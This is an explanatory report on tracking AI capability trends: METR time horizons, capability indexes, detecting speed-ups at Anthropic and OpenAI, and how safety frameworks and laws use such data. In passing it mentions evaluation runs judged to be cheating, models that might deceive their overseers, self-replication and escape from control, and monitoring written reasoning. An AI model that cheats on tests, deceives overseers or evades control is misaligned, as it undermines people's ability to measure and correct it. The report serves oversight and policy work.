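Running old models on the new suite is the most direct way to compare it with the old one. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old suite. It skipped the others because they had been far from the leading models of their time, were no longer available, or needed major changes to the scaffold. METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew them.

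Evaluators who can run only a few repeat tests should include models from both ends of the series. METR's hybrid trend lacked repeat tests at the early end, where they would have helped most.

AISI's two lines, one for a simple scaffold and one for the best available scaffold, are a good pattern to follow. The simple scaffold stays the same, so changes in its results come from the models. The best available scaffold gives a better estimate of what someone could do with a model today, which matters more when a developer is deciding on safeguards. METR's usual practice is closer to the second, since it chooses a scaffold to suit each model. Evaluators need both lines. Even a fixed scaffold eventually stops working for some models. For example, GPT-3.5 and its predecessors could not use METR's current tools without substantial changes.

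Held-back tasks help keep a series of results comparable in two ways. If METR adjusted its scaffolds on the same tasks it uses to calculate horizons, it could gradually fit the scaffolds to those tasks, which would help later models more than earlier ones. Private tasks also help show whether a model was trained on public ones. If a new model does much worse on private tasks than on public ones of the same length and type, its public score is probably inflated. However, outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes.

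Outsiders can check much of the rest if evaluators publish the result of every run. METR has done this for both the original suite and the January one, which let ErnestScribbler, as well as Nguyen and Fithian, recalculate its horizons with different methods. A published record should also mark the runs that reviewers judged to be cheating, so readers can apply one rule to every model. It should also include a dated list of changes. METR keeps one on its time-horizon page, but the entry for the March correction omits how much any horizon moved.

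### Linking different tests with a capability index

Even a well-kept suite covers a limited range of difficulty and a few kinds of work. A capability index combines many tests into one scale by estimating how able each model is and how difficult each test is at the same time. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lewis gives its formula as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

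Here *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of different ability. As before, σ is the logistic function, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

Suppose four models have taken one or both of two tests. Test A is easy and Test B is hard, and only models Q and R have taken both.

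| Model | Score on Test A | Score on Test B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Q | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | not tested | 73% | 3 |

We can set Test A's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1, because the scale needs a starting point and a unit. P's score of 27% means log-odds of −1, so its ability is −1. The same calculation gives abilities of 0 for Q and 2 for R.

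The log-odds of Q and R are also 2 apart on Test B, so it separates models as sharply as Test A does and its α is also 1. R scores 50% on Test B, so the test's difficulty equals R's ability, which is 2. S scores 73%, or log-odds of 1, so its ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. S is therefore four units above P, although they have never taken the same test. The formula also predicts that S would score about 95% on Test A, which someone could check.

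The link depends heavily on the shared models. If R had scored 27% on Test B instead of 50%, Q and R would be only one unit of log-odds apart on it. Test B's α would then be 0.5 and its difficulty 4, and S's estimated ability would rise from 3 to 6 with no change in its own score. With only one shared model, we could not estimate α for Test B and would have to assume a value.

A real index uses many more scores and finds the values that fit them best overall, so one odd result matters less. But the data are still sparse. The ECI covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, according to Lewis, and a typical model has been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Human exams that use the same mathematics may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

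METR's formula has nearly the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that METR estimates difficulty from people, before any model attempts the task. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI gives up this outside reference to combine many benchmarks, which makes its numbers harder to interpret. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, because it had changed the scale.

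An index can therefore continue a series when one test saturates, if enough models have taken both the old and new tests. It can do little to correct for cheating or a change of scaffold, because these alter the scores it is calculated from.

### Whether the units are equal

On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. In his August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. In the example above, the step from Q to R is twice as large as the step from R to S only because we assumed a logistic curve. The logistic curve also makes the step from Q to R twice as large as the step from P to Q, but with a straight line it would be 1.65 times as large on Test A.

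Lewis cites a comparison in which Epoch's logistic curve and a straight line with cut-off ends fitted the benchmark data almost equally well, so there is little in the scores to favour either. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall picture would look much the same with both.

Lewis's more serious point is that the tests change along with the models. People design new benchmarks to separate current models, and he calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The formula can allow for this through α, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Lewis accepts that his analysis is far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks might really be sharper and the index might be handling them correctly.

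Time horizons are measured in equal units of human working time, but equal increases in the horizon may not be equal increases in capability. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, that one update would be a larger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd. Measured in doublings, the same update is about 9% of the distance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6. METR's results are consistent with both scales, so they don't show which one better reflects capability.

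Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in models' time horizons may partly reflect how long tasks take people. If the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder, steady improvement in a model's ability would produce exponential growth in its horizon. In METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of roughly six percentage points on the whole set of tasks.

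This is a strong objection to statements such as "the new model is twice as capable" or "this was the biggest leap yet". It also weakens claims that capability in general is speeding up, since the scale can make a curve bend. It is a much weaker objection to the uses of a trend that matter for early warning.

Evaluators can still rank models, as Lewis agrees. A model that scores higher on a reasonable test is probably more capable, even if nobody can say by how much. Developers can still check whether a model has reached a threshold, provided they define it by a result on a particular test, such as a 160-hour horizon or a working copy on another machine. Evaluators can also spot a surprisingly low score by comparing it with the usual scatter around the trend.

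Forecasts hold up only if the pattern stays regular on the chosen scale. Suppose the best time horizon is one hour, then two, then four, at equal intervals. A line fitted to the logarithms predicts eight hours next, while one fitted to the hours themselves predicts about 5.3. Forecasters can use past results to choose between the two lines, but equal units of capability would not help them choose. A line through the logarithms has fitted METR's data much better, and a year's extrapolation from January 2026 came close to the November result.

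Longer forecasts could be wrong if the scale has another irregular stretch. Human time and difficulty have a roughly steady relationship over most of the current range, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why this should continue for longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises between 40 and 160 hours, a small improvement in models could raise the horizon from one to the other, and a developer planning around two more doublings would have far less time than the formula predicts. If difficulty rises steeply in that range, the horizon could stall while models kept improving. Evaluators can check for either by plotting difficulty against human time, but only after models have attempted enough tasks of that length.

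## Detecting a change in the speed of progress

A forecast based on a trend can also fail because the pace of progress changes. On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. On November 24, it reported a much sharper change in data that OpenAI had just published about its own models. Both findings compare a recent rate of progress with an older one, so no test of a single model could have produced them.

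Anthropic now needs this kind of comparison to apply its own safety policy. As Cotra explains, the version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold with two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating that research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic needs old results to check the first condition and an explanation for the speedup to check the second.

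### How to find a trend break

A trend break is a point where the slope of a series changes by more than its usual scatter explains. To look for one, researchers fit a single straight line to the whole series, then two lines that meet at whatever date gives the best fit, and compare how far the results lie from each fit.

Nine hypothetical models, released three months apart, score 100, 103, 107, 110, 114, 121, 127, 135 and 141 on an index. The best-fitting straight line rises 5.2 points per quarter and is typically off by about 2.2 points. It is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which suggests a bend. Two lines that meet at the fifth model, rising 3.5 points per quarter before it and 6.8 after, are typically off by less than half a point.

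A better fit is not enough, because two joined lines always fit at least as well as one. The extra slope and the free choice of date let them follow random ups and downs in a series that has no break. One common safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra flexibility:

$$\text{BIC}=n\ln\left(\frac{\text{SSE}}{n}\right)+k\ln n$$

Here *n* is the number of models, SSE is the sum of squared errors, and *k* is the number of parameters the researchers fitted. The version with the lower BIC is preferred. Two joined lines need two more parameters than one line, so with nine models they must cut SSE by at least 39% to have the lower BIC. In the example they cut it by 97%. With 13 models, the number in OpenAI's series, a cut of about a third would be enough.

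Researchers can also test directly whether chance could explain an apparent change in slope. They generate thousands of artificial series that have a single slope and the same scatter as the real one, find the best-fitting break in each, and count how often adding a break improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data. If that almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the change.

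In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter standard, judging each curve by how well it predicted the results of models that had not been used to fit it. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to one date, checked their predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the test. On three of its four measures, including METR's time horizons, the best predictions came from using two lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

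The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. A single line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. But WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change in speed.

Even with a long early record, evaluators cannot detect a change in pace immediately. In the earlier lead-time example, they had five results spread over two years, with a slope of 2.8 doublings a year and a scatter of 0.6 doublings. If the pace then doubled and they tested five more models over the next six months, two standard errors on the difference between the slopes would be 3.1 doublings a year. That is larger than the change itself, 2.8, so they could not be confident that the change was real. Testing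 five models over a full year instead would reduce the two standard errors to 1.7, which is enough to detect the change, but progress would already have been running at double speed for a year.

The date of a break is usually less certain than its existence. The trend lines before and after the break lie close together near the point where they meet, so the estimated date depends on a few results. Anyone who matches a break to an event, such as a model release, should allow for an error of several months.

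### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

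The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends considerably on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain this gap, METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or 3.

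Much of the disagreement among readers was about the shape of the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Scores for unreleased models are evidence against this interpretation, and adding recent ones raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

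In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) refitted the points on METR's chart in several ways. A fit with a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards matched the data quite well, with the new slope 1.63 times the old one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos raised this ratio to 1.69. dprkay's best guess was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old speed for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old speed, but dprkay acknowledged that the apparent change could be noise that happened to match people's expectations.

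A one-off jump and a steeper slope lead to very different forecasts. On METR's line, Anthropic's score rises 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Anthropic will gain about 15 points next year if a one-off jump supplied 14 of last year's 29, but about 29 if the slope has changed. Another year of results should show which happened, but a developer may have to decide on safeguards before then.

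Outsiders can examine the index scores but not most of the evidence that convinced METR. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material.

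The redactions weaken the published case for what caused the speed-up much more than the case that it happened. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing the change to AI. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on whether AI caused the change, which is the point that matters most for Anthropic's threshold.

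Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Still, METR saw far more than any other outside group. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models may plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra's own reading of the assessment is that Anthropic has now met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

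### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-back sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased model that OpenAI had also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

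If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these slopes mean that the probability its models typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

The ratio of seven is less certain than the break itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates it at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is also large partly because the earlier line is so flat. If loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before 2026, the same recent slope would be only three times as steep. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

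Mowshowitz also relays doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-back data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape could be an artefact. Another concern is that, with GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces for a model to predict. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and exaggerate the later break. But this would not explain why loss fell so quickly during 2026, unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

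OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the series as part of a proposal to base limits on AI development on such measures. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling steadily before 2026, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable.

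Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Its main weakness is that it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the next stage of training. That effect can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed this 22-point gap, which is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale.

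OpenAI's loss has a clear break in February 2026, but METR found no break around that time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index. Any account of the autumn's findings has to explain both this mismatch and the speed-up at Anthropic.

### Possible causes

METR's preferred explanation for Anthropic is that AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra works out how large the effect on researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Models improve through growth in training compute and more efficient methods. If each contributes half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast. If efficiency contributes two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

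Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

$$\text{speed of efficiency gains}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the speed of efficiency gains takes nine times the effective labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra reaches the tenfold estimate mentioned earlier by allowing for easier ideas running out. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times. This gives the explanation some support, but it is an informal self-report, and Cotra's formula is a very simple model.

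But Claude Opus 4.5, dprkay's candidate for the start of the speed-up, came out in November 2025, after the October date at which METR divided its data. dprkay also notes that a model that helps researchers cannot affect the results immediately, because people need time to learn to use it and new models take time to train. METR accounts for this timing by giving other factors a larger role in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them. Of 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, one called it the biggest factor and another put it in the top two.

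Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, rather than because of AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still active in November 2026, nostalgebraist observes that progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024, but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the industry's most advanced models should now be improving at four times the original speed, but they are not.

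This explanation fits several of METR's findings. A late start would make Anthropic's earlier slope unusually shallow, which METR lists among the reasons its ratio could be too high. It would also help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers, who had sped up sooner. METR's evidence on compute does not clearly rule out this explanation, since Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reasoning training without its total compute growing any faster.

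On the other hand, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, so the explanation only works if Anthropic didn't substantially expand its reasoning training until months later. Late reasoning training also can't explain why loss fell faster at either company in 2026, because reinforcement learning barely changes pretraining loss.

Another LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), proposes a more ordinary cause for OpenAI's loss in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for further large training runs, which outsiders usually estimate take three to four months each.

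gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat. It explains why the break is so sharp, why it falls in early 2026, and why Anthropic's curve, with no long flat stretch before it, bends less. It also implies that the recent slope overstates OpenAI's lasting pace. Nine months at 0.156 a year lowers loss by about 0.12. Averaged with the two nearly flat years before them, the decline is about 0.06 a year, well under half the recent rate.

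None of this explains why the capability indexes have no break in February. In a 5 December research note, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output. Some models keep improving their answers as they write more, while others gain little after the first few pages. Benchmarks usually let models write for as long as it helps, so improvement in this ability can raise scores even when loss stays the same.

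On this account, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output, as with o3, and its progress in 2026 came more from pretraining. The index could then rise steadily throughout, but only if one kind of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up. That would be quite a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and computing power from one to the other. Techkoll reports that METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than METR's full reports.

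All four explanations could be partly right. The first two offer different reasons for the speed-up at Anthropic, while gw's is about OpenAI's pretraining and the METR note is about the mismatch between loss and benchmarks.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about the next year, and some of them researchers could check now with old models and records.

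| Explanation | Prediction | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI research | Progress keeps getting faster as models improve, at every company that relies on them heavily | Efficiency gains at each company before and after its researchers adopted AI agents |
| Reasoning training reached Anthropic later | Anthropic's index keeps rising at its new rate without speeding up again | Compute spent on reinforcement learning for each Anthropic model |
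| Delayed pretraining gains arrived together | OpenAI's loss falls more slowly once the backlog runs out | Training compute for each of OpenAI's 13 models |
| Models differ in their use of output | OpenAI's benchmark results show a break in early 2026 if every model has the same output limit | Old and new models tested again at several output limits |

The most useful step would be to plot the loss of each OpenAI model against its training compute instead of its release date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI simply trained larger models after a pause. If their loss is below the curve, OpenAI's methods have improved. That improvement could come from AI assistance or from two years of accumulated human work, so researchers would also need to know when OpenAI developed each method.

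The test of output limits is the easiest for outsiders to run, because it needs only access to finished models. Evaluators could give GPT-4o, o3 and the main 2026 models the same tasks, limiting each model first to a short answer, then to ten times as much text, then to a hundred times as much. If the note is right, o3's advantage over GPT-4o should shrink greatly at the shortest limit, while the 2026 models should keep much of theirs. But evaluators can run this test only while they still have access to the older models.

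The two explanations for Anthropic, AI assistance and late reasoning training, are harder to separate because both predict a steeper slope so far. A further increase in the slope would favour AI assistance. A steady slope would favour late reasoning training but would not exclude AI assistance, since, as Cotra argues, AI must help more and more just to maintain a faster pace. A record of how much reasoning training went into each model would be more decisive. A passage Mowshowitz quotes shows that METR had access to data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, but the public version omits the details.

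The older results were essential to noticing this change. If OpenAI's series had begun with GPT-5.3, it would show a rapid fall in loss but not that the fall was unusual. But the results fit several possible causes, and the records that could help decide between them are internal to OpenAI and Anthropic.

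## How governments and developers can act on trend data

A developer that knows how fast its models are improving can decide when to start work on a safeguard, how often to test, and whether to slow down. A government can use the same information to choose what to ask of developers. Only a few written rules refer to a rate of progress, and most other uses are still proposals.

### When to start building safeguards

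A developer needs to start building a safeguard while the lead time is still longer than the build time. By November 2026, the best agents had a horizon of about 40 hours, two doublings short of the 160-hour threshold in the earlier example. That leaves a lead time of 14 months if the doubling time is seven months, about nine months if it is 4.3, and about seven months if it is 3.6. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready in time only if the doubling time is seven months.

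Some safeguards improve quickly. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get the second to answer certain malicious requests. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested, but a developer can evidently strengthen this kind of safeguard within one generation of models.

Other safeguards are unsolved research problems. For example, nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way to monitor a model whose written reasoning no longer shows what it is doing. A developer that can't estimate how long a safeguard will take can't tell whether the lead time is long enough, so it can only start work at once or slow the development of its models.

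Anthropic's original safety policy pledged that the company would stop building its tools if it believed they had outrun its ability to control them, according to a summary by Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. Anthropic has since loosened that pledge. A developer with no firm commitment to stop has even more reason to start work on safeguards early, because if they were late, it would go ahead with weaker protection.

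The rate of AI progress has changed at least one company leader's public position. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, previously favoured investing in risk prevention without deliberately slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for wanting to slow the growth of AI capabilities, the first being that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer.

Anthropic also uses the rate of progress in its July 2026 threshold, which depends partly on whether capabilities are advancing at twice their earlier pace. Most company thresholds depend only on what a model can do.

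### How often to test

Developers' safety frameworks say when they will test for dangerous capabilities and how the results affect what they do next, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains. Many also set a warning level below the threshold itself. How far below it should be depends on the rate of progress:

$$\text{warning level}=\text{threshold}\times 2^{-(I+E+S)/D}$$

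Here *I* is the interval between tests, *E* is the time needed to run a test and decide what to do, *S* is the time needed to finish the safeguards, and *D* is the doubling time. The interval counts in full because a model could pass the warning level the day after a test.

If a developer tests every three months, takes a month to evaluate the results and needs a year to finish its safeguards, it needs 16 months' notice.

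| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Warning level for a 160-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.3 | 33 hours |
| 4.3 months | 3.7 | 12 hours |
| 3.6 months | 4.4 | 7 hours |

At the faster rate, a developer that set its warning level at 33 hours in early 2025 and never revised it would get about eight months' notice instead of 16. It should also allow for unexpected jumps. Allowing for a gain of 0.7 doublings, like the one from Claude Opus 4.6, would lower the last warning level in the table to about four and a half hours.

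A warning level at a quarter of the threshold is simpler and gives two doublings of notice. That is 14 months if the doubling time is seven months, but only about seven if it is 3.6 months. At the faster rate, a developer that tests every six months and finds a model just below the warning level would have a little over a month left at the next test.

The first company frameworks used fixed intervals. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months, to catch improvements made after training. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of such improvements. Anthropic also set its warning level a sixfold increase below the danger level, so that a model would not go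 from below the first level to the second between tests. The formula uses the same reasoning, with time in place of compute.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, explaining that frequent testing led to rushed, lower-quality work. That is a fair reason, since poor elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. But models then began to improve faster, which is a reason to test more often. If horizons double every seven months, they grow by about a third in three months, whereas if they double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months.

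In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind dropped the fixed numbers and said it might test more often, or move its alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety margin was no longer adequate. The testing schedule should depend on the trend in this way, but the framework doesn't state what rate would trigger a change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has followed its own rule.

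### Which risks to track

Developers also have to choose which abilities to test regularly. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies reduced the role of self-replication in their frameworks.

Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically bring in stricter ones. Google DeepMind's first framework included a critical level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves. The February 2025 version removed that level and added new ones for models that might deceive the people overseeing them.

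OpenAI's April 2025 framework sorted risks into "tracked" and "research" categories. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either too fast or too permanent to fix afterwards. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. OpenAI put autonomous replication and long-range autonomy among the research categories, which covered abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria. Only tracked categories came with capability thresholds and required safeguards.

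There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. Self-replication alone does not let an AI system harm anyone, and many of the abilities that would make a replicating system dangerous, such as breaking into computers, fall under cybersecurity. In early 2025, researchers also disagreed about whether weak models had already replicated themselves, which made it hard to call the risk measurable.

When the companies made these changes, there was no public trend data to support or challenge them. AISI published its replication series only in December 2025, and Palisade's tests came out the following May. Both showed large gains, but under simplified conditions, so they do not show that OpenAI's decision was wrong. They are relevant to two of OpenAI's five criteria, because the risk has become more plausible and researchers can measure it better.

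A developer that moves a risk off its main list may stop testing for it regularly, and then have no trend data when it needs to reconsider. OpenAI could avoid this by naming a fixed replication test, running it on every major model, and stating in advance the score at which replication would become a tracked category. This would take much less work than maintaining a full set of safeguards against replication.

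All three companies still considered autonomy important, mainly because of what it could do for AI research. Anthropic's checkpoint shows how quickly a level set in human working time can become outdated. On METR's measure, the leading models went from two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They crossed almost all of the checkpoint's two-to-eight-hour range in six months, the longest gap Anthropic's policy then allowed between tests. METR's figures are for a 50% success rate, so a model would have needed somewhat more ability to do such tasks reliably.

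### What laws and governments ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring developers to use trends. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess. One is loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

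The Code requires providers to define tiers of risk, at least some of them in terms of capabilities. Providers must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and providers may draw on forecasts made with other companies.

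A provider could use METR's results to estimate when its models will reach the next tier. If that tier began at 160 hours and the provider's best model had a 40-hour time horizon on 20 November 2026, two doublings at 3.6 months each would give a date in late June 2027. METR's interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, gives a range from late March to mid-September. A provider with only one test could still guess a date, but it would have trouble justifying a range.

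The Code also calls for quicker, lighter tests at set points between full assessments. Providers can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things, so they can choose an interval that is too long. They send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an estimate has ever led a provider to change its plans.

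US state laws are less demanding about the future. As Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, several now require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include a model evading its developer's control. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal model use, by default every three months.

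SB 53 does not require developers to say when they expect to reach a threshold. The quarterly summaries could eventually form a series, but only if companies report comparable results, which the law does not require. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on published safety plans and on reporting incidents after they happen.

The California law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This threshold is already a poor guide to which models matter, because it can exclude models that advance the state of the art. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere, were trained with less.

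In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for companies above a certain size. It acknowledged that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggested that a threshold based on capability might eventually make more sense. With a record of how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, legislators would know how often to revise a compute threshold.

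The UK government publishes trend data but has not tied rules to it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that it "should not be read as a forecast" and that its tests do not capture everything that determines real-world effects. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), says that the report makes no policy recommendations, that tracking early signs of autonomy is essential, and that the report will become a regular publication.

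This warning limits what a minister can do with AISI's figures. Its eight-month doubling time for cybersecurity tasks describes the period from 2023 to 2025. Predicting a date from it requires assuming that the rate will hold, which AISI has not endorsed. The figure can still justify preparing sooner, especially as AISI describes eight months as an upper bound. A law that set a deadline by extrapolating the trend would need other evidence and a way to change the deadline if the rate changed.

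### Limits on the pace of development

If a safeguard will take longer than the lead time, a developer can also try to lengthen the lead time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

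When Pachocki released OpenAI's loss data on 22 November, he proposed that companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to go past each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example was a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would not have to guess how long such research will take, because each limit would stay in place until the work succeeded.

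Pachocki is worried about the range of loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He expects transformative new capabilities in that range but does not know which ones. OpenAI's newest models are already below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

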